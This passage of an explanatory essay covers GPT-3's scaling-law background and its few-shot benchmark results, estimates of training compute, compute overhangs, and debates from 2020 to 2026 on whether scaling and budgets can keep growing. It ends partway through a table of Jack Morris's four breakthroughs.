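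Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their formulas had limits. At around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, their law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed, so at least one of the laws had to fail by that point. They thought the point could be ten times higher or lower. They also had no solid theory of why the laws held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats scaling laws as local fits to data, because different experiments can produce different slopes.

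It was also unclear what a lower loss would mean in practice. Kaplan and colleagues compared falling loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies drive it.

### What changed in GPT-3

GPT-3 tested whether the trend would continue. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. "GPT-3" usually means the largest, which had 96 layers and could take in 2,048 tokens at a time.

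GPT-3's architecture was almost the same as GPT-2's. The main difference was that some layers let each token attend only to nearby tokens, a technique from the earlier Sparse Transformer. Brown and colleagues described their whole approach as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training.

To train GPT-3, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to 570 gigabytes. It then added books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit, and trained the model more often on the sources it considered higher quality. Training went through the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average, but covered less than half of the filtered web text.

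The loss continued to follow a power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. This supported the scaling laws, although the loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Brown and colleagues' more surprising finding came from putting examples in the prompt.

### In-context learning

In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Here is a prompt for one of the tasks that Brown and colleagues devised, with invented examples:

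```
Remove the extra symbols from each word.
k!e.t/t-l e = kettle
r.i v!e/r = river
b-a.n!k =
```

The model should continue with "bank". This prompt is few-shot because it contains several solved examples. A one-shot prompt would contain only one, and a zero-shot prompt would contain just the instruction and the final line. In most tests, GPT-3's few-shot prompts had between 10 and 100 examples.

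Fine-tuning on these examples would change the parameters and produce a separate version of the model for the task. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged, and the model processes the examples as part of its input text. When it predicts what comes after "b-a.n!k =", attention lets it use the earlier lines. If the next prompt is a request for a French translation, the same network can attempt that.

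Models may learn this ability by predicting the next token because ordinary text often contains repeated patterns, such as vocabulary lists, quizzes and tables. A model that recognises such a pattern can predict the next item better, which lowers its loss.

On the symbol task, GPT-3 scored 8% zero-shot, 45% one-shot and 67% few-shot. Smaller models gained less from the examples. GPT-2's developers had already tried in-context learning, but GPT-3's results in 2020 provided new evidence that it could work well and that it improved as models grew.

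It is less clear how much GPT-3 was learning from the prompt. Brown and colleagues thought it probably learned the symbol task from the prompt, since such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web. But it must have learned French during pretraining, and a few translated sentences could only help it recognise the task. They left open where most tasks fell between these extremes.

### GPT-3's results

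The table shows some of the GPT-3 scores that Brown and colleagues reported in 2020. Most of the best earlier results came from fine-tuned systems.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
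| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

TriviaQA is probably the most impressive result. The earlier system had been fine-tuned for the test and could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 could use only what it had learned in pretraining. Solved examples can also indicate the required form of an answer. In LAMBADA, they show that the passage should be finished with exactly one word, which isn't normally clear to a model. However, the same prompt format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

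GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task, slightly better than a fine-tuned BERT that used nearly 500 times as many labelled examples. However, the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

GPT-3 was especially bad at comparing two pieces of text. One SuperGLUE task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task without success. They suspected that reading only from left to right was part of the problem, in which case BERT's design might have done better. GPT-3 also translated well from Romanian into English, with a BLEU score of 39.5, but scored only 21.0 in the other direction.

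Arithmetic improved abruptly with model size. GPT-3 solved all the two-digit additions and 80% of the three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain this. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

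In another experiment, about 80 Americans tried to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For articles from a deliberately bad model, the figure was 86%.

Some of the test questions were in GPT-3's training text. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove them, but a bug caused their filter to miss some, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore rescored GPT-3 on the questions that had no detectable overlap. They marked two tests as doubtful and left out several others, but most scores barely changed. This is reassuring, though the remaining questions may have been easier, which could hide an effect of memorisation.

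Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up a model trained only on prediction would probably reach a limit. GPT-3 sometimes repeated or contradicted itself in long texts, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge. It also needed far more text than a person does. *Multimodal Deep Learning* cites an estimate that a young American child hears about 6 million words a year. At that rate, hearing all of GPT-3's training text would take roughly 35,000 years. Brown and colleagues suggested adding images, learning from human judgements and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

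### How people received it in 2020

Gwern Branwen (2020) saw GPT-3 as the start of a new era. His essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is dated 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared. The hypothesis is that neural networks generalise better and gain new abilities as they are trained with more data and compute. Branwen wrote that he and many others had expected diminishing returns from size, and that GPT-3 had surprised them.

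nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger, was much less impressed. He was no opponent of language models, and ran a Tumblr bot that used GPT-2. But in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, written within days of the release, he argued that GPT-3 "is just a bigger GPT-2". Several groups had been enlarging transformers since 2019, and this was another step in the same direction.

Some readers objected, including one who complained that nostalgebraist was dismissing standard benchmarks because he found them tedious. Nostalgebraist replied by asking what the paper's main significance was supposed to be, and granted that there might be a case for the flexibility of few-shot prompts.

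Nostalgebraist's view is hard to fault as a judgement about ideas, since Brown and colleagues described their method in much the same way. It was also reasonable to doubt GPT-3's practical value in May 2020, because anyone with enough labelled examples could usually get better results by fine-tuning a smaller model.

But this comparison gave little weight to the work of collecting examples for every new task. It also left out GPT-3's ability to do tasks from a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly lacked, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarizes a discussion among researchers, reports that participants found it remarkable that this ability came from a larger model and more data alone. Several expected the trend to continue with still larger models.

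It is hard to know which reaction was more common. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Branwen recalls "much scoffing" and a consensus that the paper was disappointing. He had an interest in remembering it that way, because it made his own prediction look bolder.

The doubts continued after 2020. The post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not.

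## How much of the jump to GPT-3 was bought with computing power?

OpenAI gave GPT-3 almost the same design as GPT-2, so nearly all of the improvement came from a larger model and more training text, both of which require more computing power. Comparing GPT-3 with earlier and later models is harder, because language models before GPT-3 had used very little of the compute that AI companies could already afford.

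### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token comes from counting the steps of training. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network, calculating for each parameter how to change it and what correction to pass to the layer below. Each of these two calculations takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass adds four operations.

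training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, this gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule leaves out the computation attention uses to compare pairs of tokens, but for GPT-3 that adds only one or two percent. It also counts only the final training run, not the company's experiments and failed attempts.

When companies keep the numbers of parameters and tokens secret, as they often do, researchers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of training and the share of that speed the chips reached. For this share, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", usually assumed 33%. The news site Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 95 days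 at 33% comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

These figures are rough. OpenAI estimated that training the 2017 transformer took about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Vaswani and colleagues had estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for their big model. The second figure is three times the first, about the difference one would expect if OpenAI allowed for idle chips and Vaswani and colleagues did not. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

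### Before and after GPT-3

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-1, GPT-4 and Grok 4. The training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is among the largest with a published estimate.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent translation system | 2016 | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 1/46 |
| Transformer, big | June 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1/14,000 |
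| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | About 2 × 10²³ | About 2/3 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1/18,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

GPT-3 used about 18,000 times as much compute as GPT-1, which came out 23 months earlier. It had about 1,500 times as many parameters and trained on about 12 times as many tokens, counting repeats. The compute comparison uses Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-1. OpenAI's own estimate, based on chip time, is almost five times as high, which would make the increase nearly 4,000 times.

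Compute has grown much more slowly since GPT-3. Grok 4 came 62 months later and used 1,600 times as much, which is about fourfold growth a year. Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, compute grew about 170-fold a year. If fourfold growth continues from Grok 4, compute will reach 18,000 times GPT-3's level in the spring of 2027, nearly seven years after GPT-3. The same increase took less than two years between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

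The scaling laws give a rough idea of what these increases should buy. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with training compute raised to the power 0.050:

- From GPT-1 to GPT-3: 18,000^(−0.050) ≈ 0.61, a 39% lower loss.
- From GPT-3 to Grok 4: 1,600^(−0.050) ≈ 0.69, a 31% lower loss.

Under this formula, five years of growth in compute after GPT-3 would bring somewhat less improvement than the two years before it. The comparison is only illustrative. Part of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't cover. Kaplan and colleagues also expected their laws to conflict at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. By the rule of six, training such a model would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than either GPT-4 or Grok 4 used.

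### Catching up with Go

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about two-thirds as much compute as GPT-3, two and a half years earlier. When OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018, DeepMind had already used roughly 10,000 times as much compute on AlphaGo Zero.

The largest training runs in AI hardly grew between late 2017 and mid-2020, while language models went from using a tiny fraction of the record amount of computing power to setting a new record. This makes the growth up to GPT-3 look less like a general acceleration.

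Some researchers call this a compute overhang, meaning that much more compute is available than people are using for some purpose. If someone then finds a method that uses it well, abilities can improve very quickly, because nobody has to wait for better chips or bigger data centres. However, this can happen only once. After language models caught up with the largest training runs in the field, they could grow only as fast as budgets and hardware allowed.

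Measuring from GPT-1 also makes the jump to GPT-3 look bigger. OpenAI estimated that Google's production translation system of 2016 took about 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, nearly 400 times as much as GPT-1. GPT-3, almost four years later, took only about 46 times as much as Google's system. The estimate for that system is particularly uncertain because OpenAI had to guess a factor of about 32 for extra training data. But it shows that GPT-1 was a small experiment even by the standards of language research.

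The ideas of 2017 to 2020 still mattered despite the overhang. Google could have spent AlphaGo Zero's budget on a giant LSTM in 2017, but the network would have had to process text one step at a time, and nobody had good evidence that the result would be worth the money. The transformer and the scaling laws helped remove these obstacles.

A company also probably couldn't have moved all of AlphaGo Zero's compute to a language model. Much of that compute went into playing games against itself. Many chips can play separate games with little communication, whereas chips training a single large network have to exchange results constantly. OpenAI noted in 2018 that such limits had restricted how large a model anyone could usefully train. So the overhang was probably smaller than the ratio of 10,000 suggests.

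### The trend that stopped

In a May 2018 post, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 300,000 since AlexNet in 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. In a later addition to the post, OpenAI found that training compute had also doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

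OpenAI expected that the rapid growth might well continue for several more years. It estimated that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. If spending started at $5 million and doubled every 3.4 months, it would reach a trillion dollars in five years, after fewer than 18 doublings. Cheaper chips would have delayed this somewhat. Carey (2018), writing for the research group AI Impacts two months after OpenAI's post, warned that experiments would quickly become unaffordable at that rate of growth.

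The growth had already almost stopped. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated the compute used in the largest experiments he could find and found that it had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten times in the three years before. He thought that staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million.

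Readers of the post challenged Lyzhov's figure of 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. An earlier estimate was 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. The difference came mainly from how people read a sentence in DeepMind's announcement about using 16 chips for each agent. The earlier estimate counted 14 days of training for each of 600 agents, while Lyzhov argued that the agents had trained one after another. Another reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with circuit boards and that the right figure was 6 × 10²², which made the slowdown look slightly worse.

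| Period | Growth in training compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, 2012 to late 2017 | 300,000 times | 3.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | About 1.5 times | 4 to 5 years |
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 18,000 times | 1.6 months |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 1,600 times | 5.8 months |

This explains how some people could see explosive growth around 2020 while others saw stagnation. The second row covers the largest runs of any kind, and the third only OpenAI's language models.

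The largest training runs started growing again after the pause that followed 2017, and a 2022 forecast that budgets had peaked soon proved wrong. But growth was slower than before the pause. If the largest runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the record in July 2025 would have been about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, nearly 70,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

### Did language models break with their own past?

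The record of training compute is not enough to determine whether language models improved unusually fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, discussed a version of this question in 2021. Christiano generally expects AI to improve along fairly smooth trends, and argued that earlier AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky, who expects sharper jumps, offered the transformer's role in text prediction as a possible counterexample.

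One reader replied that the transformer's effect was hard to see in results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers had long used to compare language models. Scores had improved fairly smoothly since at least 2014 and kept improving at about the same rate through 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models appeared. The reader accepted that progress might have sped up after 2017 but thought the record was too short to show it.

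These comparisons usually use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. The table gives approximate results for some leading models.

| Date | Model | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | LSTM | 78 | 4.36 |
| Late 2017 | LSTM | 48 | 3.87 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 36 | 3.58 |
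| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 | 3.02 |

The loss fell by about 0.16 a year between the two LSTMs, by 0.23 a year from the second LSTM to GPT-2, and by 0.45 a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3. So the claim of smooth progress is fairly accurate until 2018, but the pace then increased.

However, the later results come from a different kind of test. The LSTMs learned only from the Penn Treebank's own training text, which has about a million words. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from vast numbers of web pages and were then tested on the Penn Treebank without further training. A huge network trained on only a million words would mostly have memorised them, so the older test could not have shown how much scale helped. The transformer's arrival in 2017 had little effect on results on this benchmark, and progress sped up when OpenAI started to use much more compute to train on much more text.

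### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be partly right, since a model's loss can fall smoothly while some of its skills appear abruptly. GPT-3 was far better at arithmetic than the next largest model in its series, but its loss was not comparably lower.

One possible reason is that many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model has the same chance of getting each step right.

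| Accuracy on each step | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% is a large improvement, but it hardly changes the test score. Raising it from 90% to 99% lifts the score from 35% to 90%. Someone who looked only at the test score would think the skill had appeared suddenly, although the model had been getting better at the steps all along. GPT-3's mistakes in carrying a 1 fit this explanation, because they suggest it had learned part of the procedure.

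Another possible reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit that the model could work out by adding. If the model guesses evenly among the ten digits, its loss on that token is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). If it learns to add perfectly, the loss on that token falls to zero, but the average loss falls by only 0.000023, which is too little to notice on a graph.

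Giving partial credit lets researchers predict a skill if the model improves gradually at each step, but it won't help much if the model learns the skill all at once. In that case, they can't predict the skill from a smooth loss curve either. Under either explanation, a company could estimate the loss of a model ten times larger quite well before training it, without knowing what the model would be able to do.

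### Chips, power and money

Training compute grew about 18,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Repeating that growth from Grok 4 would take a training run of about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Transformer quotes an estimate by You, a researcher at Epoch AI, that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. At that rate, a run of 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP would take about 1.8 billion chips. NVIDIA's H100, the standard chip when You made the estimate, draws up to 700 watts, so that many would need about 1.3 terawatts, more than a third of the world's average electricity use. Better chips and longer training would reduce the number of chips, but not by nearly enough to repeat the growth in two years.

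Companies face limits well before this point. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of the year in which he spoke to the publication Transformer. Training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have required about 800,000 H100s running for months. Even a smaller run could have taken up half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". The company needed those chips to answer users' requests and run experiments.

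This competition for chips mattered less in 2020, when GPT-3 was a research project that OpenAI had not yet sold to anyone. A reader of Lyzhov's post objected in 2021 that much larger models would need to earn back their costs. Companies have since had to weigh each large training run against the revenue from serving existing models.

Electricity supply is also becoming a political matter. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). Companies can still build elsewhere, but local opposition can make large sites slower and more expensive to develop.

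### The supply of text

Training text may run short before chips do. GPT-3 used 300 billion tokens, which was relatively little for a model of its size. The later Chinchilla study recommended about 20 tokens for each parameter. Combining this with the rule of six gives a way to estimate how much text a given amount of compute calls for:

compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(compute/120)

N is again the number of parameters. For Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the recommendation implies about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, though xAI may have chosen differently. A run with 100 times as much compute would call for ten times as many of each, including about 410 trillion tokens. Epoch AI has estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at roughly 300 trillion tokens, although the true figure could be about three times higher or lower.

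A company can train on the same text several times, though each repeat helps less, or it can generate new text with a model. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, finds that such synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on the quantity and quality of text are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. By its account, a lack of good web text should have slowed progress in 2025, but reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace.

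Forethought, a research organisation, also notes that companies are paying for data that doesn't exist on the web. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and start-ups turn real software into exercises that models can practise on. The supply of training material can therefore grow, but each new example costs money, whereas OpenAI could take most of GPT-3's text from a public archive.

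### Is scaling reaching its limits?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Stanford published the third report on 10 November 2026. According to the summary in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021. But it also thinks scaling is running into limits on data and compute, and that the focus is moving to reasoning and to the compute a model uses while it answers.

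Constantin adds that the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and considers the compute for leading models too expensive. It predicts that further progress will depend more on better algorithms, compact models and longer reasoning. The panel also writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", which matters because larger training runs depend on investors, who expect a return.

AI100's warning partly supports the view that the growth up to GPT-3 cannot be repeated. But it concerns one way of improving models, so it is not evidence that AI has stopped improving. Smith reports that the same panel calls the pace of the last five years unprecedented and expects to be just as surprised by the next five if that pace continues. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Index, published seven months earlier, states that AI capability is "not plateauing" but accelerating.

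Outsiders have a harder time judging whether larger pretraining runs still work. In late 2024, unnamed employees of leading companies told reporters that models trained with far more compute than GPT-4 had improved only modestly. If a lack of good text was the cause, the scaling laws could still be correct, since they assume that training data grows with the model.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far, provides some public evidence. OpenAI reported that it correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, compared with 38.2% for the smaller GPT-4o. The gain was substantial, and GPT-4.5 achieved it without step-by-step reasoning. But OpenAI had also improved its training methods, so the gain can't all be credited to size. OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and few customers had a use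 for better factual recall at that price.

Training compute was nevertheless still rising in 2026, according to Stanford HAI, although reported parameter counts had stayed near one trillion for three years and several leading companies no longer disclosed theirs. This suggests that companies expect more compute to be worthwhile, but it doesn't show how they divide the compute. They may be using more of it for reinforcement learning and less for the kind of increase in network size that OpenAI made with GPT-3.

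## Who says that mostly applications followed GPT-3, and what is their argument?

Limits on chips and text would matter less if researchers kept finding better methods. In a 2022 essay, *We have achieved noob gains in AI*, a doctoral student writing as phdead argued that they had largely stopped finding them. "Noob gains" is a weightlifting term for the quick progress beginners make before they slow down, and phdead thought AI had just used up its easy gains.

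Several better-known people have since made claims that sound similar. Most of these are narrower, and some of the people making them expect AI to keep improving quickly.

### The argument of 2022

phdead was answering people who had seen recent results in text, images and biology and concluded that research was accelerating. The reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. The famous systems of 2019 to 2022 were mostly large transformers.
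2. The advances that made large transformers possible dated from 2018 or earlier.
3. Hardware and budgets could not keep growing as they had.
4. So gains would slow in the most studied areas, and more of the progress would come from new uses.

phdead described famous systems such as AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), AlphaStar, DALL-E 2 (which draws pictures from descriptions) and Chinchilla as giant transformers with some parts added for each task. In phdead's view, the hard work was finding out how to fit a transformer to a new problem, and the public paid attention only later, when a company enlarged the result. phdead considered AlphaFold 2 and DALL-E 2, for example, mostly bigger versions of predecessors that few people had noticed.

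These examples fit the argument less well than phdead suggested. DALL-E 2 relies on a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in stages. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, nobody expected diffusion models to "come out of nowhere in June 2020", a month after GPT-3, and take over image generation. AlphaFold is also a poor example of progress through size. *AI and Compute*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used it to argue that a system could make great progress on an old problem without record amounts of compute.

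According to phdead, the enabling advances were transformers, self-supervised learning and pipeline parallelism. Self-supervised learning means training without human labels, as in BERT's pretraining. Pipeline parallelism means splitting a model that is too big for one chip across several to train it. Engineers might put layers 1 to 12 on one chip and layers 13 to 24 on the next, then pass small batches of text through them in sequence so that both chips stay busy. phdead acknowledged that computer vision was an exception to the 2018 date, because self-supervised learning overtook training on labelled pictures there only in 2020.

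The argument about money was that chips no longer doubled in speed every two years, the largest training runs already cost around ten million dollars, and companies were reluctant to spend much more on services that earned nothing. "No one is willing to spend billions of dollars on training runs yet," phdead wrote. Better software wouldn't help much either, because by 2022 researchers rarely had to wait for it.

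The conclusion also depends on no new idea making much better use of existing compute. phdead granted that someone might find one, but said this had always been true. That is a reason not to count on a breakthrough, but it doesn't show that breakthroughs had become less likely. phdead called the essay a lightly edited first draft, not an airtight argument, and in the replies predicted "a chilly fall. Not a full winter".

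### Gwern's restatement

Gwern Branwen disagreed with the essay but restated its argument more clearly in the replies. In his version, fairly small innovations such as the transformer had let researchers exploit a compute overhang, and recent progress came from this one-time gain. Models would not get much larger than PaLM, a Google model from April 2022, for the foreseeable future. Research on the fundamentals had, if anything, slowed, because everyone was busy applying the transformer. Further progress would therefore have to wait for new ideas, which arrive unpredictably.

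phdead called the summary "spot on" and added that the overhang also came from 30 years of improving chips and from NVIDIA's work on adapting its chips to neural networks.

Gwern agreed with phdead that recent progress came almost entirely from hardware and better use of it but, unlike phdead, he expected that progress to continue. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from the same year, he wrote that "scaling continues; the curves have not bent".

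### The other replies

One reader drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history, reasoning that if a few ideas had been enough for years of progress, a single new one might be enough for several more years. Another thought researchers already had techniques they had barely tried, because enlarging transformers had worked so well that they hadn't needed anything else.

Another objection concerned forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Someone who predicts a stall but keeps the same date for AGI must also expect progress to speed up later. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expects AGI in 2042 and thinks it will take 100 units of progress, or five a year. After reading phdead's essay, the forecaster lowers the estimate for the next five years to two units a year. That leaves 90 units for the last 15 years, so progress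 would have to average six units a year, three times the rate during the stall. The objection has less force against phdead, whose essay gives no date for AGI.

The most useful reply in hindsight was about training budgets. Its writer thought they were unlikely to grow much further, but said they could if more useful models earned more money and so attracted investment for still larger models.

### Earlier versions of the argument

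Another reader pointed out that Ben Garfinkel had made much the same argument three years earlier, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019). OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every few months, and presented this as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems. Garfinkel thought it could just as easily be a reason to expect less progress. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. They had now learned that the improvement had taken much more compute than they thought, so each unit of compute must have achieved less, and they should expect less from any compute added later.

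He also noted that in other sciences, people usually treat rapidly rising costs as a warning. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending grows exponentially while they develop new medicines at a steady rate.

By 2022, CSET thought that a slowdown in the growth of compute "may have already begun". It cited the expense of training, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of managing traffic between many processors. CSET still expected AI to advance, but more through better algorithms, better hardware and methods designed for particular applications.

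### What happened to budgets and models

CSET was right that compute couldn't keep growing at the old rate, as the slower growth between GPT-3 and Grok 4 shows. phdead's stronger claim, that budgets were already close to what companies would pay, was mostly wrong.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| One of the largest training runs, 2022 (phdead's figure) | About $10 million |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | About $500 million |
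| All OpenAI's compute for research and development, 2024 | About $5 billion |
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion |

The OpenAI estimates come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimated the Anthropic figure in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, using documents that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, published before selling shares.

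If phdead meant the price of a single run, the essay was more accurate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts published estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. People who expected faster growth were too optimistic. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

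But companies now spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu found that the share for final runs was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. This makes it harder to say that companies merely enlarged a known design in this period, although many of the experiments may have tested how to enlarge it.

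phdead's forecast about budgets failed mainly because AI services started to make money. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that serving customers cost it only $2.38 billion in the later period. The company isn't reliably profitable yet. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, it made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion from April to June 2026 but still had an operating loss of $693 million over the six months. This is close to what the reader had described in 2022, with useful models paying for larger ones.

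Gwern also failed to foresee this. He predicted in 2022 that the largest technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he called this his "most important wrong prediction" and wrote that ChatGPT had panicked the companies into abandoning their caution.

The forecast that models would stop growing quickly after PaLM was right if size is measured in parameters. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* describes a model with 540 billion parameters and reports that it beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tests. Reported parameter counts have since stayed near one trillion. Gwern also predicted this slowdown, but for another reason. After the Chinchilla study, he expected companies to spend extra compute on more training text instead of more parameters. He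 limited his forecast to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Compute kept growing, though parameter counts do not show the increase. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, which by the rule of six comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Grok 4 followed five months later with about 200 times PaLM's compute.

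Some people made the opposite mistake. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post that appeared soon after GPT-3, argued that the model's estimated cost of $5 million was insignificant for a large company and that projects 100 times larger would follow within months. The post was right that companies could afford much more, but GPT-4, which came fairly close to that size, took almost three years to appear.

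phdead's remaining forecast was that gains would slow in the most studied areas. Text is probably the most studied area of all, and models improved on the MATH benchmark much faster than forecasters had expected. A single benchmark can't settle the matter, but the result is hard to reconcile with a chilly fall.

### Jack Morris on old ideas and new data

Jack Morris made a different argument in a 2025 essay, which Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI*. He summarized the history of language models as four breakthroughs and argued that each mattered because it let networks learn from a new kind of data.

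| Breakthrough | Morris's date | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 2012 | ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures |
| Transformer language models | 2017 | Text from the web |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 2022 | People's judgements of which text is good |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Verifiers, programs that check whether an answer is correct |

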